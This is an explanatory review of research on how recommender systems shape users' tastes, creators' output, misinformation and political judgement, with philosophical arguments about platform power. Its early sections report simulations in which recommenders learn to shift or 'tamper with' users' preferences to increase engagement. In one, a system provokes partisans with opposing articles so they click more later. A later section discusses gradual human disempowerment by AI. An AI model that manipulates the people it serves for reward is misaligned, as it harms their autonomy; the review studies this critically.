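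Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, examined how much worse off such shifts leave users. In their simulation, users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users towards those tastes. They compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that can maximise reward over a long period. They also trained a version with a penalty for changing users' tastes. The table shows the value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of tastes.

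| Tastes used to judge the items | Short-sighted | Plans ahead | Plans ahead, with penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes the user would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31% over the short-sighted recommender, but users ended up with items that had no value by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender moved people in the same direction, though less far. The penalty largely prevented this shift, but it lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop of about 30% slight, but few companies would agree. Engagement was only about 8% lower than with the short-sighted recommender.

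The last row uses random recommendations to approximate how tastes would have developed without a recommender. This standard is cautious and could penalise a system for introducing someone to music they would never have found by chance. The researchers acknowledge that their method will sometimes penalise harmless changes.

They also trained a model on the simulated users' logged choices to predict, before launch, how a new recommender would change tastes. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the worst one's total score, predicting 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. A platform could run a similar check on its own logs, though it might underestimate the harm.

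In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans define manipulation more strictly. A recommender can learn "user tampering" if influencing people's opinions would increase its expected reward. It exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned in a world where recommendations couldn't affect opinions.

Their simulated recommender made 30 suggestions to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The researchers assumed that seeing the opposing side's articles made partisans more likely to click on their own side's. With left-leaning users, the recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, before switching to left-wing articles, which they were now more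 likely to click on. The researchers found tampering with four of the five types of user, but not with the centrist.

The strategy works only if opposing views provoke people in this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite studies in which opposing views did so, but the evidence is mixed. In Meta's trial of like-minded sources, people saw more posts from the opposing side, and this had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

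### What researchers have seen on real platforms

In all three simulations, the researchers chose how recommendations would affect tastes. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

The conditions exist for a recommender to learn to choose posts for their later effect on the user, but this doesn't show that any real one has. YouTube and Meta have worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations, and Carroll and colleagues report that such work has brought significant gains on real platforms. Recommendations can also have lasting effects, as when people on X keep following accounts that the algorithm showed them. Established tastes may be fairly hard to change, though, since people on the Indian platform TipTop kept sharing and searching for content they liked after the recommender stopped supplying it.

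Outsiders can't apply the definition of user tampering directly, because they would have to retrain the system in a world where recommendations have no effect on opinions. A platform could run a more practical test by randomly giving some users a ranking optimized for long-term results and others one optimized for immediate results, then switching both groups to the same feed after several months. If the groups still chose differently, that would show that the two rankings had affected their tastes differently.

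### A bedtime campaign that kept people up

There is some evidence from a real platform that feedback also runs from users to the recommender. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign to get people to go to bed that raised use at night by nearly 15%. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos for a large Chinese platform, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week. The boost ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed.

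The reminder was a clip of less than 30 seconds, and only 18% of the group with the boost received one, compared with 2% of the control group. Even so, eight weeks later the boosted group's use at night was still 3.6% higher than the control group's. If the whole increase during the campaign came from people who received a reminder because of the boost, their use at night almost doubled that week.

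According to the paper, the recommender had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have liked. Since it rarely showed them any, it collected little data that could correct the mistake. The campaign forced it to show them more, people responded well, and their responses changed what it recommended after the campaign ended. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations going to games rose by about 4%, and the share going to books fell by about 2%. The categories that gained were generally those popular with people who watched a lot of celebrity content.

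The paper infers this retraining from changes in people's feeds, and some details don't fit that explanation well. Celebrity entertainment's share rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than that of games or anime, which is odd if the system had discovered a hidden taste for celebrities. People also watched a larger share of what the platform recommended in almost every category. Either better recommendations or a new habit of watching late at night could explain this.

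The paper also treats each user's days as separate observations, which makes the results look more precise than they are. In the worst case, eight days of data on one person would contain no more information than one day, and the standard errors should be √8 ≈ 2.8 times as large. The increase in night use would still be nearly 13 standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the small changes in categories are less certain.

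The campaign therefore kept people on the app, probably in part by changing the recommender. This is a problem for regulators who want platforms to encourage breaks, because the recommender also learns from reminder videos shown in the feed. A platform would need to track use for weeks afterwards to know whether its reminders helped.

### Creators learn what gets attention

People adjust their posts to the response they get, which changes what a recommender can choose from. In a 2021 study, William Brady and colleagues analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users and found that people who received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later. Two experiments with a total of 240 people supported the idea that this feedback caused the change.

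These rewards came from other users, so the same learning could happen with a chronological feed. Ranking can strengthen it by showing an outraged post to more people, which brings the post more likes. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, argue that users quickly learn to share whatever grabs attention, even when it's inaccurate. They recommend adding a reward for accuracy, and report that this can reduce misinformation while maintaining engagement.

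Professional creators have more at stake and often watch their numbers closely. After Facebook began rewarding comments and reshares heavily in 2018, a political party in Poland told the company that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. The party attributed this to the new algorithm, according to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021. A party might prefer to blame Facebook for its own choices, but parties rarely admit to running more negative campaigns.

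In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026), Clementson argues that research has paid too little attention to how ranking affects what people post. Most experiments test whether a ranked feed changes its reader's beliefs. But people who post also learn from ranking what will spread, and this gradually changes what is available for everyone to read. Clementson calls this a "selection environment" and argues that it could do serious damage even if a few months of a different feed changes nobody's mind.

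Selection can change the mix of posts on a platform even if no creator changes style, because creators who get less attention may be more likely to quit. Suppose 20 of a platform's 100 creators post outrage. Because outrage gets more attention, only a quarter of these creators quit each year, compared with half of the others. Newcomers replace everyone who quits, and one in five newcomers posts outrage. After a year, 15 of the original 20 remain and nine of the 45 newcomers join them, making 24. If this continues, the number settles at about 33.

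Clementson's article is a commentary, and the size of the effect on real platforms is unknown. The Bluesky experiment didn't test the argument directly, because it changed what participants saw, while the reach of their own posts still depended on other people's feeds. The argument could therefore still hold even though people with an engagement-based feed didn't significantly change what they posted over eight weeks. For a direct test, a platform would have to change how it ranks some creators' posts for all their viewers, then track those creators' posts for months.

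### When ranking and sharing reinforce each other

Ranking can favour misleading posts even if creators don't adapt and readers don't change their minds. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) shows this with a model in which posts and people's views lie at various distances from the truth. Each person clicks on a post, and may also like or share it if it's close to their own view. A click earns the post one point, and a click followed by a like or share earns 1 + η, where η is the extra weight the platform gives these interactions. Posts with more points rank higher, which brings them more clicks.

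The model assumes that people with more extreme views are more likely to like or share. In its simplest version, someone whose view is x standard deviations from the centre does this for posts they agree with, with probability

p = 1 − e^(−x²/2).

The probability is zero for someone exactly at the centre, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

Suppose people click on posts from either side equally often. The model then implies that about 1.5% of clicks on a perfectly accurate post lead to a like or share, compared with 8.4% for a post one standard deviation from the truth. If η is 0, both posts earn one point per click. If η is 10, the average points per click are

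accurate post: 1 + 10 × 0.015 = 1.15

misleading post: 1 + 10 × 0.084 = 1.84.

The misleading post moves up the ranking, gets more clicks and earns still more points. A post two standard deviations from the truth earns about 1.49 points per click, because few people hold views extreme enough to agree with it. The ranking therefore helps moderately misleading posts most.

Raising η increases engagement, but what people click on is then further from the truth on average, and the gap between what the two sides read widens. Giving each side its own ranking widens that gap further. Germano and colleagues suggest taxing likes and shares, which would lead a profit-maximising platform to choose a lower η.

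The result depends on the assumption that extremists share more than moderates. If moderates shared more, the same formula would promote accurate posts. The assumption is reasonable for politics, where a small group of mostly extreme accounts writes nearly all the posts. The model also places the truth at the centre of opinion, which makes the mathematics easier but means that someone who is right when most people are wrong counts as a source of misinformation.

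Facebook's 2018 change amounted to an increase in η, so Germano and colleagues looked for its effects in surveys from Italy and the United States. They compared people who were more exposed to the change, such as Facebook users, with people who were less exposed, before and after it:

estimated effect = change among the more exposed − change among the less exposed.

If a measure of extremism rose by five points among Facebook users and two among everyone else, the estimated effect of the update would be three points. Germano and colleagues conclude that the update contributed to more extreme views and more affective polarization.

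This method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if Facebook had kept its old algorithm. But Italy held a general election in March 2018 and the US held midterms that November, and online campaigning may have affected Facebook users more than other people. Moderates may also have been more likely to quit Facebook that year, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over its handling of personal data. The remaining users would then look more extreme even if nobody's views had changed. The surveys support the model, but they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

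### Similar problems without engagement ranking

Some of these patterns can arise without engagement-based ranking. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a platform with 500 users, each played by a language model. The users' politics, age, religion and interests came from a survey of American voters. At each of 10,000 steps, a user could write a post about the news, repost something or follow someone.

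By the end, about 92% of follows were between users on the same political side. The most-followed tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

Half of each user's timeline consisted of strangers' posts that had attracted a lot of engagement, so Larooij and Törnberg aren't quite right to describe these problems as arising without recommendation algorithms. A second version, in which the strangers' posts appeared in chronological order, is a better test of that claim.

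Attention was much less concentrated in the chronological version, where the most popular user had an average of 56 followers, compared with 203 under engagement ranking. But users still mostly followed others on their own political side, and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger. In this simulation, engagement ranking caused much of the inequality in attention but wasn't necessary for the political sorting or for partisans' extra influence. Larooij and Törnberg attribute those to reposting, which affects whom people follow by introducing them to new accounts.

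The researchers also tried other changes, including hiding follower counts and showing people more posts from the other side, and most did little. Favouring empathetic and well-reasoned posts worked best against partisanship. It cut the share of follows within a side to about 87% and substantially weakened the link between partisanship and influence, but concentrated attention on fewer posts. The researchers call their results upper limits on what such reforms could do. However, the changes to ranking affected only the half of the timeline that showed posts from strangers, so reordering the whole feed might do more.

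A language model playing a Republican or a Democrat may also follow its own side more faithfully than a real person would. The results were similar with two other language models, but those models could share the same bias. Larooij and Törnberg present their findings as a starting point for further research.

This simulation and Germano and colleagues' model predict different results if a platform stops rewarding shares. In the model, a share affects other people only through the ranking, so setting η to zero removes the advantage of misleading posts. In the simulation, a repost also goes straight to the sharer's followers, and partisans keep their advantage under a chronological feed. On most real platforms, shares affect both the ranking and what followers receive directly. Meta's trial without reshares couldn't show which prediction is right, because Facebook users outside the trial kept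 resharing.

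## The argument that recommender systems already mediate human judgement

Most experiments on feeds compare one ranking with another. Some philosophers and computer scientists make a broader claim, that recommender systems already stand between people and much of what they form judgements about, whichever ranking a platform happens to use. In the summary of Torrens and Carrasco-Farré's *Why algorithms may be making political polarization worse than we think* (2026), these systems "do not simply organize content; they help organize perception." The argument has four premises:

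1. Recommender systems select much of what people consider.
2. Platforms design that selection around goals their users did not choose.
3. The selection affects people's judgements.
4. Few people can inspect the selection or contest it.

The conclusion that feeds mediate judgement requires only the claims about selection and its effect on judgement. Even a feed that users had designed themselves and could fully inspect would still mediate their judgement. The claims about goals and inspection are reasons to object to the mediation, or to ask platforms to justify it.

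### Mediation, influence, manipulation and control

Suppose a town is about to vote on a tram line, and 50 people have posted about it. A resident opens an app and sees three of the posts. The table lists four different things critics might mean when they say the app affected the resident's judgement.

| Relation | What it requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | The system determines which material reaches the person, and in what order | The app picks the three posts |
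| Influence | A different selection would have led to a different judgement | Three other posts would have made the resident less keen on trams |
| Manipulation | The influence compromises the person's ability to decide for themselves | The posts frighten the resident out of weighing the costs |
| Control | Someone can reliably steer the judgement to a result of their choosing | The company can get a yes or a no, whichever it wants |

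The definition of manipulation follows *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, an essay by the political philosopher Seth Lazar for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Lazar also counts cases that may not have been intended by anyone, such as a platform adding to affective polarization across a population. Many people call something manipulation only if it is intentional. On that narrower definition, a ranking that picked frightening posts simply because they got clicks would have influenced the resident without manipulating them.

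Influence can also be harmless. An accurate estimate of the tram's cost might change the resident's mind, and few people would object. So a change of opinion in a trial doesn't show manipulation, and it shows control only if someone could have chosen its direction. The basic argument depends on mediation and some influence, but some versions depend on more.

### Why the mediation might matter

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, treats feeds as an early case of a machine pursuing a badly specified goal. In *Human Compatible*, quoted in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms That Change Us*, he writes that these algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" but directly influence billions of people. Designers typically program them to maximise clicks, expecting them to do so by finding items that people like. But an algorithm could also get more clicks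 by changing people to make them more predictable. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be easier to predict. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a bold and surprising claim and asks what evidence supports it.

In the BBC's Reith Lectures, Russell said that social media algorithms have done more than any dictator to change people's "cognitive intake", according to Computing's *Social media*. Intake is what people see and hear, so this is a claim about mediation, and the number of people who use feeds makes it fairly plausible. Russell also said that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to maximise its own reward. This is a much stronger claim, because it requires that the algorithm has learned to shift users' preferences. A Berkeley team that included Russell has used simulated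 users to show how this could happen. CITRIS, a University of California research centre, wrote that the work revealed certain recommender systems "try to manipulate" people's preferences and moods, which makes it sound as though the team had found a real platform doing so.

*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires. Lazar's argument that recommender systems have this power doesn't depend on what their algorithms have learned to do. Intermediaries have always had some of it. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago learns what the people around him believe and want, and uses this to shape how they treat each other, but he can work on only a few people at once. Laws and languages shape millions of relationships, but they change slowly and can't adapt to each person. A recommender system reaches billions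 of people and adjusts to each of them. One executive can also change it, and Lazar gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg's decision to alter Facebook's feed to reduce the spread of polarising posts.

Lazar concludes that platforms govern their users, and that anyone who governs has to answer for the ends they pursue, the procedures they follow and their right to be in charge. A company might do well on the first two and still fail on the third. Lazar thinks Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, often reaches reasonable conclusions by careful procedures, but it has authority only because Facebook created it. Lazar doesn't conclude that platforms should give up their power over users, which could also protect users from each other.

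Lazar imagines a virtual city called Pre-Emptopolis to show that governing needn't involve threats. Its designers have made it impossible to break the rules, so nobody needs to be coerced, but residents could still ask what gave the designers the right to choose the rules. Real feeds control their users far less, but Lazar's argument doesn't depend on manipulation or complete control.

James Williams, who worked at Google before studying the ethics of technology at Oxford, is more concerned with what people fail to do while an app holds their attention. In *Stand Out of Our Light*, Williams (2018) uses three kinds of light to describe what is at stake. The "spotlight" is a person's attention to what they are doing now, which a notification can interrupt. The "starlight" is their longer-term goals and values. The "daylight" is the capacities, such as reflection and self-regulation, that let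 them form goals in the first place. Williams writes that without these capacities it becomes harder to "want what we want to want," a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

Williams sees a political danger in this because democracy assumes that citizens can deliberate. In the Nautilus interview *Modern Media Is a DoS Attack on Your Free Will*, Williams compares the technology to a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a website with so many requests that it can't respond to real visitors. But Williams is wary of calling heavy use an addiction. Deller (2018) explains in *Nine Dots Prize winner James Williams on Stand Out of Our Light* that this label sets the bar for change too high, since a design can frustrate people's goals without making anyone an addict.

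The evidence is strongest for effects on what Williams calls the spotlight, our attention to immediate tasks, and weakest for effects on the daylight, our general capacity to reflect. In one small experiment, ten minutes of TikTok made people forget something they had planned to do. Most people offered time limits in Allcott and colleagues' trial used them, which suggests that their apps had been taking time they wanted for other things. But no trial has shown that a recommender weakens people's general capacity to reflect. Williams's version of the argument depends on feeds influencing how people spend their time and attention, so it could be right even if feeds never changed anyone's political opinions.

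In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) treat recommenders as part of a much larger change. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI gradually replaces human work and thought, even if no AI system seizes power. They describe culture as a set of ideas and practices that compete to spread. Until now, these have all depended on people to survive and spread. This has favoured useful ones, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, and has limited the harm from bad ones, because communities that adopted the worst tended to fail. That protection weakens if AI systems can create, select and spread culture themselves.

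Recommender systems already do some of the selecting in human culture. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human creators cater to the "tastes" and quirks of recommendation algorithms, and suggest that creators may increasingly cater to AIs as AIs consume more culture. They imagine a stage where human culture flourishes but matters less and less, and compare its position to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America today.

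Current feeds fit this account only partly, because they still learn from human reactions. A video that bored everyone would soon stop spreading, however highly the software had rated it. By Kulveit and colleagues' own reasoning, this dependence on people is a safeguard, though an imperfect one, because they also warn that a fast enough search for whatever engages people could find things that are both appealing and deeply harmful. Their account requires people to lose influence over culture, but not a machine that controls anyone. It also depends on a forecast of AI progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume, openly or not, that AI will keep progressing without interruption.

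### Editors, friends and the chronological feed

The claim that recommenders select much of what people consider is clearly true of time spent on apps such as TikTok, but less clearly true of people's lives as a whole. Most American adults don't often get news from social media, and everyone also hears things from family, colleagues and television. People also scroll past many posts without thinking about them, so a feed determines what they could consider more than what they do consider. The claim is therefore fair for heavy users, but it would be hard to defend if "much" were changed to "most".

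A common reply is that other people have always filtered information. Newspaper editors choose the front page, and friends choose which stories to pass on. Lazar accepts this and lists curators, critics and media companies among the older go-betweens. The reply is right that mediation isn't new, but a single system on a very large scale can have different effects from many small ones. Suppose 100 newspapers have equal numbers of readers, and each moves its readers' opinions by two points in a random direction. The changes mostly cancel, and the average opinion across all readers typically moves by

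2 / √100 = 0.2 points.

If all these people instead used one feed with a two-point bias, the average would move by the full two points. This comparison overstates the difference, because newspapers in the same country often share a bias, and a personalised feed can push different users in opposite directions. The calculation shows why a small bias matters more on a big platform, but it is not evidence that any platform is biased.

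Another reply is that removing the ranking would also impose a choice. A chronological feed gives more exposure to people who post often, and somebody has to decide that this is acceptable. Lazar makes the same point in the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and compares a platform to an authority that chooses a community's language and can change it overnight. The authority couldn't stay neutral, because any language makes some things easier to say than others.

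This argument is a good answer to anyone who wants a feed without mediation, but it also supports the claim that feeds mediate, since it implies that every possible feed does. Mediation can't be a complaint by itself, so critics have to say what is wrong with a particular ranking or with how a company chose it.

### Goals the user did not choose

Recommenders weren't always designed to maximise engagement. GroupLens, one of the first, helped people in the mid-1990s sort through posts on the discussion network Usenet. Users rated posts with a single keystroke, and the system tried to predict which others they would rate highly, according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*. Its goal was close to one its users had set. Most large platforms now earn their money from advertising, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that maximising short-term clicks and views suits that business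 well.

The fact that users didn't choose the goals doesn't show that the goals work against them. Newspaper readers don't choose what the front page is for either. Platforms also use signals other than clicks. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* reports that Meta and others have been working for some time on adding more direct feedback from users. The objection to unchosen goals is strongest where those goals conflict with what people say they want, as with political posts on Twitter.

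In *The Faulty GPS*, a chapter of the book, Williams compares these technologies to a navigation device that keeps taking its owner to the wrong place. Any reasonable person would return it to the shop. The comparison works well for someone who opens an app to answer a message and is still watching videos an hour later, but less well for someone who opened it to pass the time, because that person had no specific goal.

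Vendrov and Nixon (2019), in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, suggest ways to let people tell a recommender system what they want. Users could say in plain language that they want to get fitter or see more of their friends. Once a month, they could also see how they had divided their time between politics, sport and entertainment, and say how they would have liked to divide it. But almost nobody uses the detailed controls that platforms already offer, because setting them up takes too much effort.

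To show how much this could matter, Vendrov and Nixon estimated that people spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, which comes to

2.4 billion / 24 = 100 million years of human time per year.

If better recommendations improved that time by 1%, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life annually. But the 1% is an assumption, and not all of that time depends on recommendations. In a 2021 update, they conceded that the evidence linking recommenders to concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", but they didn't think their main argument depended on it, which was that work on recommenders would help with the wider problem of making AI systems act on human values.

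In *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), Jonathan Stray, who later led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and colleagues describe cases where platforms changed their recommenders to serve values such as diversity, well-being and accuracy. The usual method, which they call "values engineering", is to have people label examples of a value and then train software to recognise it in new items. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a synthesis by a team from computer science, law, psychology and other fields, lists relevant values and ways to measure and design for them.

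These methods could bring a feed closer to its users' goals, but they wouldn't reduce mediation. Vendrov and Nixon want recommenders to serve what people would want if they had more information and more time to think. Such a system would have to judge what that is, so users would rely on it for more than they rely on feeds for today. Vendrov and Nixon acknowledge that people who came to trust well-behaved recommenders might hand too many decisions to AI, and that a company could use its ability to reduce anger in a feed to increase it instead.

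### Small effects on opinion

Experiments are the most direct challenge to the claim that selection affects judgement. Switching on X's algorithm changed political opinions only slightly, and Meta's trials detected no effect on them. If feeds had the power over minds that Russell describes, these trials should probably have found larger effects.

The basic argument requires only that selection makes some difference, and on X it did. The trials also compared two feeds that both select what people see. If researchers moved readers from one newspaper to another and their opinions stayed the same, both papers might have the same large influence, or newspapers might have none. Trials in which people leave Facebook come closer to measuring the effect of the whole platform, and their results on political attitudes are mixed.

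Besides opinions on policy, judgement includes deciding which issues matter and working out what other people think. On X, the algorithm changed people's priorities, and on Bluesky, engagement-based ranking made users see their network as more hostile. But if defenders of the argument answer every null result by saying that the real effect lies in something the trial didn't measure, no evidence could count against it.

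Users also make their own choices and don't always follow recommendations. On YouTube, people with partisan viewing histories watched more partisan videos than they would have by following the recommendations alone. This suggests that viewers don't simply follow the algorithm, but it can still influence what they choose. A resident who picks one of three posts about the tram has made a real choice, but the app has affected it by leaving out the other 47.

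The evidence against control is stronger. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes platforms as complex systems whose effects emerge from the design and from how users and creators respond to it. Traffic is similar, in that adding a road can slow everyone down. Narayanan notes that American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention, an effect that may not have been planned. The Chinese platform that tried to get its users to go to bed kept them up instead. Within a day, a company can change what billions of people see, but it can't reliably predict what they will think or do as a result.

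### Inspecting and contesting a feed

Anyone can now read most of X's ranking code, but a user still can't find out exactly why one post came first and another never appeared. This matters to Lazar because MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* describes a publicity requirement, under which people must be able to know how those in power govern them and to challenge it if necessary. Opaque systems may make this impossible.

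Editors don't publish their reasoning either, but all of a newspaper's readers see the same front page, so they can compare it with a rival's and complain about what is missing. On a personalised feed, each person sees a different selection, and a user who never sees posts in favour of the tram may not realise that other people do. Researchers can partly make up for this with audits, and regulators can demand internal documents. The premise that few people can inspect a feed is therefore true of ordinary users, although some institutions can do more.

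Users can contest a feed by muting accounts, tapping "not interested", switching to a chronological tab or leaving. The European Commission has preliminarily found that tapping "not interested" on TikTok stops working after a while. Leaving is harder than cancelling a newspaper, because a platform also controls access to the people on it. Lazar argues that people won't give up these systems because the benefits are too great, but that sounds more like a reason to think users consent. An experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues supports Lazar better, since many students would have paid for everyone to lose TikTok but stayed because others did.

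In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power*, Lazar argues that private companies have never held so much authority over so many people. Renée Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, agrees that design choices on platforms are a form of governance, and that the people who make them should meet standards for how they govern as well as for what they achieve. But Lazar defines governing broadly, as settling and enforcing the rules of an institution or community. This would include running a chess club, which few people think needs a democratic mandate, so the case for a stricter standard on platforms rests on how much is at stake and how hard it is to leave.

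Lazar holds that authority must come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures. It is hard to say who would make up that community on a platform with users all over the world, or how its members would vote on a ranking that changes every few weeks. Letting each person choose from rankings built by outsiders, as GreenEarth plans to do on Bluesky, avoids the need for a vote. Someone who picks a feed with less hostility would still depend on its builders to decide which posts are hostile, but could switch to a different ranking without losing touch with their friends.
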